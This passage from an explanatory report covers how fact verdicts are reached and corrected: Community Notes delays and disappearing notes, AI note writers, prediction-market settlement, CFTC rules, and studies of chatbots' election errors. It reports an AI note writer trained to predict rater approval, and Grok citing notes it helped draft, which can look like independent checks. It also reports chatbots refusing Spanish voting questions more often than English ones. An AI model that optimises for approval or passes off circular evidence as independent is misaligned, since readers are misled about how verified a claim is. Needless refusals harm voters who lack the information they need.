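- From the post to the displayed note, ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median of more than 15 hours.
- For the same interval, Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours, which a few very late notes can pull up.
- From the writing of a note to its first verdict, Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found a median of about six hours in data from September 2025 to March 2026.

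Historically, about 80 percent of a post's engagement has come before its note appeared. Studies estimate that a displayed note then cuts further sharing by 45 to 62 percent. If the 80 percent figure also holds for sharing, 20 of every 100 shares come after the note, and without the note there would have been 36 to 53 shares in that period. The note therefore prevents roughly 14 to 25 percent of the sharing that would otherwise have taken place.

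### Notes that disappear again

Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 30.2 percent later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about health or politics, and on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

The researchers then compared ratings just before and after each note appeared. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note was displayed. People whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author gave it more support, while those who usually disagreed with the author gave it more negative ratings. The researchers estimate that this split, especially the opponents' ratings, explains a substantial part of the disappearances.

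Some of the notes that disappeared may have contained mistakes that a larger audience spotted. But if opponents reject a note mainly because it embarrasses their side, the agreement that got it displayed depended only on who had seen it by then.

### True corrections that stay hidden

In June 2026 a rumour spread that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. AP's automated feed had added votes for one group of candidates and, a minute later, votes for the group that included Pratt, and somebody had taken a screenshot in between. Across the two updates he gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

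DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, counted 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked it, many with links to county records. X displayed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters were deadlocked, even though the Trump administration's prosecutor in Los Angeles had called the claim false.

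DiResta argues that party-line disagreement can become a veto on basic facts. The usual defence of requiring agreement is that people trust displayed notes because opponents have approved them, and ISD warns that more notes on controversial subjects could erode that trust. This defence has some force, since the eight notes that defended the rumour also stayed hidden, but it is weaker where public records settle the question, as they did here. When no note appears, readers also cannot tell whether nobody has written one, too few people have rated it or the two camps disagree.

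Organised raters can exploit the need for agreement. CJR reports that the owner of Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked them to vote down a note that contradicted the channel's claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note gained "helpful" status about three hours after its writer proposed it and lost that status about a day later. The timing suggests the campaign worked, although roughly three in ten displayed notes disappear anyway. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

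Hiding a bad note does not always stop it from spreading either. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that he later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes comparing a new note's ratings with those of notes that X has already displayed. A new note beats an old one if, in each camp, its support is at least as strong, its opposition is no stronger, and it has at least as many raters and at least as many raters with strongly one-sided records.

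The rule publishes a note if it beats at least five displayed notes, no rejected note beats it, and it has a minimum amount of support. All three conditions must still hold after one more strongly negative rating. The rule compares only ratings, so the earlier notes can be about any subject.

Laprevotte tested the rule on past ratings of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. He compared quality using ratings from contributors who were shown notes at random by X, since they are less likely to have sought out the subject.

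| | Number of notes | Share of random raters' verdicts that were "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Published by both systems | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| Published only by X | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Published only by the precedent rule | 35,945 | 85.8% |

If X had added the new rule alongside its own system, it would have published 39 percent more notes. When both systems published a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner, even after allowing for X's processing delays. This gain is modest compared with a delay of many hours.

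The additional notes were about as good as those that only X published, but slightly worse than X's output as a whole, which scored 90.8 percent. X's polarisation filter had rejected over a third of the additional notes, so part of the gain comes from relaxing the demand for agreement. The "helpful" label also reflects raters' judgment and does not test accuracy.

The rule changes who can manipulate the system. If X used it alongside its own rule, one established account could suppress 5.6 percent of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4 percent. But five accounts working together could get 17.7 percent of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0 percent. The rule would probably do little for corrections like those about Pratt, which already had many ratings and strong opposition.

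### Grok's effect on contributors

Indicator reports that the shortfall in Community Notes activity Zhou and Hou found after Grok's launch was statistically significant, so random variation is unlikely to explain it. This does not show that Grok caused the shortfall, because the comparison is with a projected trend rather than with similar users who had no access to Grok. The three months used for the projection also included Donald Trump's return to the White House, which could have temporarily raised activity.

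Renault and his co-authors also noticed a substantial fall in proposed notes. They suspect that people use chatbots instead of notes, but say their data do not show cause and effect. Bobek and colleagues see Grok as an early complement to notes, but their comparison of posts that drew more and fewer questions could miss such a substitution, because people who spend time asking Grok questions may write fewer notes on all posts, including those nobody asks Grok about.

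Human contributors wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, according to Purnell. The rapid loss of contributors had not continued and numbers had steadied, but the figures don't show whether they would have been higher without Grok.

### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025, though human contributors still decide which notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors run the system for X's owner, describes the entry test. Of a program's latest 50 drafts, at least 95 percent must have working links and at least 98 percent must be free of abuse. Another model predicts whether raters will like the drafts. Once admitted, a program with a net success rate of 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent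 may submit 500.

AI programs wrote about 11 percent of displayed notes in December 2025. Indicator found that eight of them wrote 50.3 percent in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, X's own program, the Community Writer, was writing 52 percent. Authorship was already uneven before the programs arrived. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that the top 1 percent of authors had written 36 percent of helpful notes since 2024. But those authors were many different people, while a flaw in the Community Writer can affect half of the notes readers see.

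Raters seem to like AI-written notes. In Purnell's data, 18.0 percent of AI notes were displayed, compared with 8.9 percent of human ones. The two groups wrote about different posts, so the choice of subject may explain some of the gap. Miller and colleagues cite a field test by Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker in which AI notes beat the human average after adjusting for the number of ratings each note received.

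The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 percent in the year after the AI programs arrived. Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work, and on 42 percent of posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. But the totals suggest that AI notes also replaced some human ones. For every 100 notes X displayed a day before, it displayed 186 afterwards. AI programs wrote at least 52 percent of the later notes, so humans wrote at most 89. This estimate is rough because it combines a share from June with a total from September.

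The Community Writer uses two versions of Grok, one of them trained on what raters have found helpful in the past. Like UMA's token holders, who earn money for matching the majority, it succeeds by predicting approval. X also treats "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a note, and passes such posts to the AI writers. Grok can therefore draft a note and later cite it as evidence in a reply. Human raters approve the note before Grok cites it, but a reader who sees it beside Grok's answer may mistake the two for independent checks.

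## What the cases share, and which safeguards held

The eight cases differ most in what happens after the verdict. After a race call, officials finish counting and certify a result, but no court or agency ever rules on most of the posts that people ask Grok about.

| Case | Inputs | Who decides | Who gains from the answer | Official process afterwards | How errors are corrected | Who bears the cost |
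|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race calls | Exit polls, sample precincts, county counts | Decision desks | Networks that call early | Full count, certification, courts | Retraction on air | Candidates and voters |
| Credit ratings | Loan data, accounts, models | Agency committees | Agencies and the issuers who pay them | None until the debt is repaid or defaults | Downgrades | Investors and borrowers |
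| Greek default | Bond terms, public documents | S&P; a committee of banks and investors | One side of each swap, including committee members' firms | None | New questions to the committee | Swap holders on the losing side |
| Midterm odds | Bets, informed by polls and news | Nobody; the exchange matches orders | Skilled traders, exchanges, media partners | Full count, certification, courts | Further trading | Losing traders, misled viewers |
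| Settlement of bets | News reports, contract wording | Kalshi's staff; UMA's token holders | Winning bettors, including some voters | Often none | Disputes before payment, lawsuits after | Traders on the wrong side of a bad ruling |
| Sources that settle bets | One map, article or thermometer | The source, through the exchange's rules | Bettors who can alter it | Sometimes a police inquiry | The source fixes its record, perhaps after payment | Other traders, threatened reporters |
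| Grok | Posts, web searches, a language model | The program | X and xAI | Rarely any | Later answers, Community Notes | Users, people wrongly accused |
| Community Notes | Drafts and ratings | A ranking program | X, and whichever side a note helps | Rarely any | Further ratings | Readers of uncorrected posts |

The people who decide seldom pay much for a mistake. S&P settled with the Justice Department about a decade after it issued the ratings, and at launch, a UMA voter who backed the losing answer lost 0.1 percent of their stake. Traders who misjudge an election do lose their own money, but those losses fall unevenly. Vincent's *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* cites a study of 1.72 million accounts by researchers at London Business School and Yale. It found that about 3 percent of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer,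 and that they profited from the losses of the rest. Less informed bettors therefore pay for a number that may be useful to the public.

### Four different failures

Shared inputs caused the most familiar failure, in which several outlets repeat one mistake. Competition between companies does not prevent it. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), which reports a test by *The Washington Post*, traced some errors to small websites that were largely AI-generated. One site put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the error. A voter who checked ChatGPT against another company's chatbot would have learned little if both had found the same site.

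Circular reliance is worse, because it makes the participants themselves overconfident. Suppose AP's vote count makes a candidate 80 percent likely to win, which is odds of 4 to 1. Traders and a decision desk both read the count and arrive at those odds. If the desk then treats the market price as separate evidence, it multiplies the two odds and gets 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Traders who hear of the desk's confidence and make the same mistake multiply 16 by their own 4 and get 64 to 1, or 98.5 percent, even though the candidate's chance is still 80 percent.

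Kalshi's agreements with AP and CNN make such a loop possible but not inevitable. AP called Alaska's Senate race about 27 hours after the price had reached 99.9 cents. The loop is harder to avoid where the rules reward it, as with UMA's voters, who earn money by matching one another.

Some verdicts change the outcome they describe, as when a downgrade pushes a weak company towards default or a race call discourages people who have yet to vote. News organisations can avoid most of this problem in elections by waiting until the polls close. Rating agencies have no similar point to wait for, because borrowers need new loans all the time.

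Finally, people may reject a correct verdict. Better data would not have helped in 2020, when the calls were right and most of Trump's voters still thought the election was stolen. Betting may give people another reason for suspicion. Election officials fear that betting will damage confidence if Americans think financial incentives are influencing results, according to PBS News' *2026's elections could test how skyrocketing trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026). Even a perfectly accurate market could have this effect, since a sceptic may take the bettors' accuracy as a sign that they fixed the result.

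### Safeguards with and without

Withholding a verdict worked best when better evidence was on its way. AP declined to name a winner in Florida at 2:16 a.m. in 2000, and within an hour Bush's lead had almost vanished. The five networks that did not wait had to retract their calls. Community Notes also withheld a verdict on the rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes, but the delay gained nothing because county records had already settled the matter. AP also told editors which counties' votes were missing, whereas X's users simply saw no note under the post.

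Disclosing sources helps only if somebody uses the information. ChatGPT had cited the website with the wrong district for Burke County, so reporters could find the owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop" and fixed the error. The networks in 2000 mostly did not mention that they shared a supplier, so viewers could not have known that five calls rested on one set of figures. AP's current role is public knowledge, yet Kalshi's settlement rule still counts AP's customers as separate sources. The remedy would be to base the rule on the number of independent vote counts instead of the number of news outlets.

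Separating judges from people with money at stake matters most when the question is vague. All fifteen firms that ruled on Greece on 9 March 2012 traded in the market concerned, but they still gave what was plainly the right answer because the contract defined a credit event tightly. UMA's voters had far more room for interpretation in the dispute over Zelenskyy's suit, so nobody could tell whether their votes reflected their judgment or their financial interest. In insurance, the state commissioners' own analysts, whom issuers do not pay, gave lower grades on average than the agencies issuers had hired. The agencies dispute what that comparison proves.

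Separation does not guarantee acceptance. Kalshi apparently had little to gain from its exception for Khamenei's death, and customers sued anyway. But separation is easy to adopt, and newsrooms can do so without waiting for a regulator. Vincent reports that the investigative newsroom ProPublica has barred its journalists from prediction markets. The same ban would clearly make sense for anyone on a decision desk whose calls now trigger payments.

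Publishing reasons and data let outsiders find mistakes, though it did not prevent them. X releases the ratings behind Community Notes and the program that ranks the notes, so Laprevotte could test a different rule on more than 850,000 of them. The committee on Greece published every firm's vote but did not explain why private investors did not rank below the central banks, so fourteen years later, critics of that ruling still have no published reasoning to respond to.

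A correction has to appear where people are relying on the mistake, and in time. The note on the fake airport video appeared under the video, and Grok began to cite the note within a minute or so. Grok later corrected its wrong date for Gavin Newsom's photographs, but this did not change the screenshot a user had already posted. The Institute for the Study of War removed the false Russian advance from its map, but only after Polymarket had paid the winners. For bets, delaying payment is therefore a better safeguard than apologizing afterwards.

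In March 2012, the European Central Bank suspended its rating requirement for Greek bonds and accepted bonds it had just refused, although their rating had not changed. This was an unusually clean test of removing private agencies' ratings from public rules, though euro area governments had to provide financial backing for the bonds. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act removed ratings from federal rules, but state insurance rules kept them, and concern about inflated private ratings is now concentrated in insurance. The insurance commissioners kept the ratings but chose to let their analysts overrule them, so a rating's effect is no longer automatic.

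Election law has moved in the same direction, so a presidential candidate's access to transition support no longer depends on whether the other side concedes. Private contracts have moved the other way, with Kalshi giving race calls a financial effect they never had in law.

### Faster counts, and officials who lie

Officials can make race calls less important by finishing the count sooner. In 2020 Florida let counties begin processing postal ballots weeks before election day, while Pennsylvania did not let them open the envelopes until that morning. News organisations called Florida within hours of the polls closing and Pennsylvania four days after election day. The margins explain part of the gap, since Trump won Florida by 3.4 points and Biden won Pennsylvania by 1.2. But Pennsylvania's lawmakers could have avoided the backlog by allowing earlier processing, and the delay gave Trump several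 days to claim that late-counted votes were suspect.

Processing postal ballots early has few drawbacks if officials keep the totals secret until voting ends. Florida also saves time by requiring most postal ballots to arrive by the time polls close, but this means it rejects some that voters posted before election day. Faster counting would not prevent every dispute. A margin of 537 votes needs a recount however quickly the first count ends, and the rumour about Pratt grew out of a one-minute gap between two updates, which a faster count would not have closed.

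Waiting for officials is good advice only if they intend to report the true result. Venezuelans who waited in 2024 got a result with no figures for individual polling stations. A United Nations panel of experts said that announcing a result without those figures had no precedent in contemporary democratic elections. The opposition could rebut the announced result only because its witnesses had collected the printed tally sheets.

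Anyone who dislikes a result can say that the officials are lying, as Trump's supporters did in 2020, so the accusation alone is not evidence. Georgia and Venezuela differed in whether officials let others check the result. Georgia answered the accusation by counting about five million paper ballots by hand, which confirmed that Biden had won. Venezuela's electoral council allowed no such check.

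Independent evidence also has limits, because an aggregate can establish who won an election without giving the winner any means to govern. The tally sheets persuaded many foreign governments, and the token holders who settled Polymarket's bet reached the same conclusion, but Maduro still began a new term.

### Rules for prediction markets in late 2026

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates Kalshi, expects exchanges to police their own settlements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) summarises the March advisory, which reminded exchanges of existing duties. They may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and they must monitor trading in real time and prevent disruptions of cash settlement. A US exchange that took these duties seriously could hardly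 list a contract that someone can decide by heating one thermometer.

In September the agency issued a more specific warning about bets on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). The speaker can decide such a bet at no cost, and so can anyone who helps to write or display the speech. *Democrats press White House on prediction market betting by staff* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Donald Trump's teleprompter operator allegedly made $100,000 by betting on his speeches. In November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley asked the White House what it does to stop its employees from using confidential information to bet.

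A new reporting rule may make such cases easier to detect. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges must collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, which would make it easier to spot one person with ten accounts. The data would not by themselves identify the UMA token holders who rule on disputes, because someone can hold a token without trading contracts.

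The fiercest legal fight is over who may regulate the markets. According to Vincent, more than a dozen states have sued, mainly arguing that the contracts are gambling, and Arizona brought a criminal case against Kalshi. Gouker's *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge* (2026) also mentions criminal charges in Utah. Much of the money at issue is in sports contracts, and the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* cites forecasts that trading in them could pass $1 trillion a year by 2030.

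The CFTC has taken the exchanges' side. In June, its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed a clearer procedure for deciding when a contract is against the public interest, including a definition of "gaming." In October, it proposed rules to confirm that it, and not the states, has "exclusive jurisdiction" over contracts on sport, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. By then, courts had split over whether state gambling laws apply, The Defiant's *US Event-Contract Rules* (2026) reports.

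In early November the agency went further and told exchanges to stop restricting access by state or explain within 30 days why they would not. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing*, points out that the agency's interpretation does not mention state courts. An exchange under a state court's order could therefore be unable to comply with both the court and the agency.

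A single federal rulebook has an advantage, because fifty definitions of a fair settlement would be hard to apply to one national contract. But it leaves the decision to very few people. When Vincent wrote, the CFTC had one commissioner and four empty seats. He also notes that the president's son, Donald Trump Jr., is connected with both Kalshi and Polymarket. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, has asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to subpoena Trump Jr. over those ties (Tupikova, 2026, *Senator Curtis Asks for a Subpoena of Donald Trump Jr*).

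Two bills in Congress deal with who may bet and on what, but neither aims to change who decides what happened. According to Senator Merkley's office, the End Prediction Market Corruption Act would bar the president, the vice president, members of Congress and other public officials from trading event contracts. Curtis has co-sponsored a bill to classify sports contracts as gambling.

Congress has also used letters. In August, senators wrote one complaining about influencers whom the exchanges pay for promotion (Senator Padilla's office, 2026). They wrote that false election posts came down only after millions of people had seen them and journalists had reported on them. Some of the same accounts were still posting misinformation as paid partners.

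Senators Warren and Curtis wrote to the heads of Kalshi and Polymarket in October, with seven questions and a deadline of 3 November, election day. bloomingbit's *US Senators Press Kalshi, Polymarket to Disclose Election Insider-Trading Safeguards* (2026) reports that they asked how the exchanges block candidates, campaign staff and polling firms, and how they detect people who trade through someone else's account. The letter cited a candidate who had bet on his own race in 2025. Kalshi fined him, suspended him for five years, and later disclosed three similar cases. The senators argued that catching some improper trades does not show that a market is well protected.

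Kalshi says it uses Federal Election Commission payroll data to block campaign staff and has set up an independent market integrity committee. The payroll data covers only federal campaigns, so it would not identify staff in a race for governor, and it would not list a pollster's employees as campaign staff. Polymarket was investigating dozens of midterm bets and had reportedly referred at least two to the CFTC.

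A low limit on stakes would reduce the incentive to cheat without requiring anyone to detect cheating. The Iowa Electronic Markets, whose record supports much of the industry's claim to accuracy, lets a trader invest no more than $500. Kalshi's limit on a Senate outcome is 6,000 times as high. An exchange that earns fees on volume needs large stakes, but they are evidently not essential to a good forecast, since by Vincent's account the Iowa market beat the polls 74 percent of the time between 1988 and 2004.

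### AI companies and election information

No comparable regulator oversaw the chatbots that answered many voters' questions in 2026. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In another survey, reported by Schaul and Duncan, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

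The companies promised to rely on good sources. OpenAI and Anthropic announced partnerships with Democracy Works, a non-profit that supplies official voting information. Google said its systems automatically check answers on elections against trusted data. Amazon said its assistant, Alexa, draws on established sources such as AP and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

*The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48 percent of the time. When they did name one, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, so about 41 percent of all the guides gave the right district and 11 percent gave the wrong one.

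Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ made the most mistakes, giving the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest, but only because they usually gave no district. Among the larger errors, ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year, and Claude told a voter in Wyoming that two candidates for state offices were running for the US Senate.

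Most guides carried a warning or pointed to official tools, often below hundreds of words of confidently worded text. Jevin West, a researcher at the University of Washington, told the *Post* that such disclaimers have limited effect, although he thought the separate links to trusted websites that ChatGPT and Claude add were a step in the right direction.

Amazon said it had found the cause of its errors and paused Alexa's voter guides. OpenAI said that it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT shows its sources. Anthropic said it had tested its models and strengthened their safeguards, and Microsoft said it was looking into the results for its chatbot, Copilot. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond. (The *Post* has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity, and Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns it.)

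Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) published a larger study, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, which covered 63 close races and 151,872 answers from seven AI products. The researchers report that in an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could have made somebody miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. They took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was close to what people type.

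The error rate depended more on the product than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote contained a false or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each of the seven products supplied the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged errors in about 7 percent of theirs.

The products also refused, failed or gave no answer more often in Spanish (32 percent of voting questions) than in English (14 percent of the same questions). Only 15 percent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. Declining to answer protects voters from a wrong district or deadline, but it leaves those who cannot read the official page in English without the information they need.

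Both studies tested voting information, not disputed results. Officials publish polling places and deadlines, so questions about them are easier than who won an uncalled race. The error rates cannot be applied directly to election night, but they give little reason to expect better performance there.

In a small test on election night in 2024, the news site TechCrunch asked chatbots who had won states that were still counting votes. Grok sometimes answered that Trump had won Ohio and North Carolina, apparently because it had misread posts about earlier elections, while ChatGPT referred people to AP and Reuters. Trump did win both states, so anyone who scored Grok's answers a day later would have marked them correct. A fair test has to record what the evidence supported when the chatbot answered. Innovating for the Public Good planned to ask about winners, legal disputes and final results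 after the 2026 vote, and its answers could be scored this way if the researchers recorded the time of each one.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, including X, to assess and reduce risks to elections. In its 2024 guidelines, the European Commission advises them to base AI-generated election information on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and to warn users about possible errors. The American companies made broadly similar promises in 2026. Neither the act nor the guidelines set a maximum error rate for chatbots.
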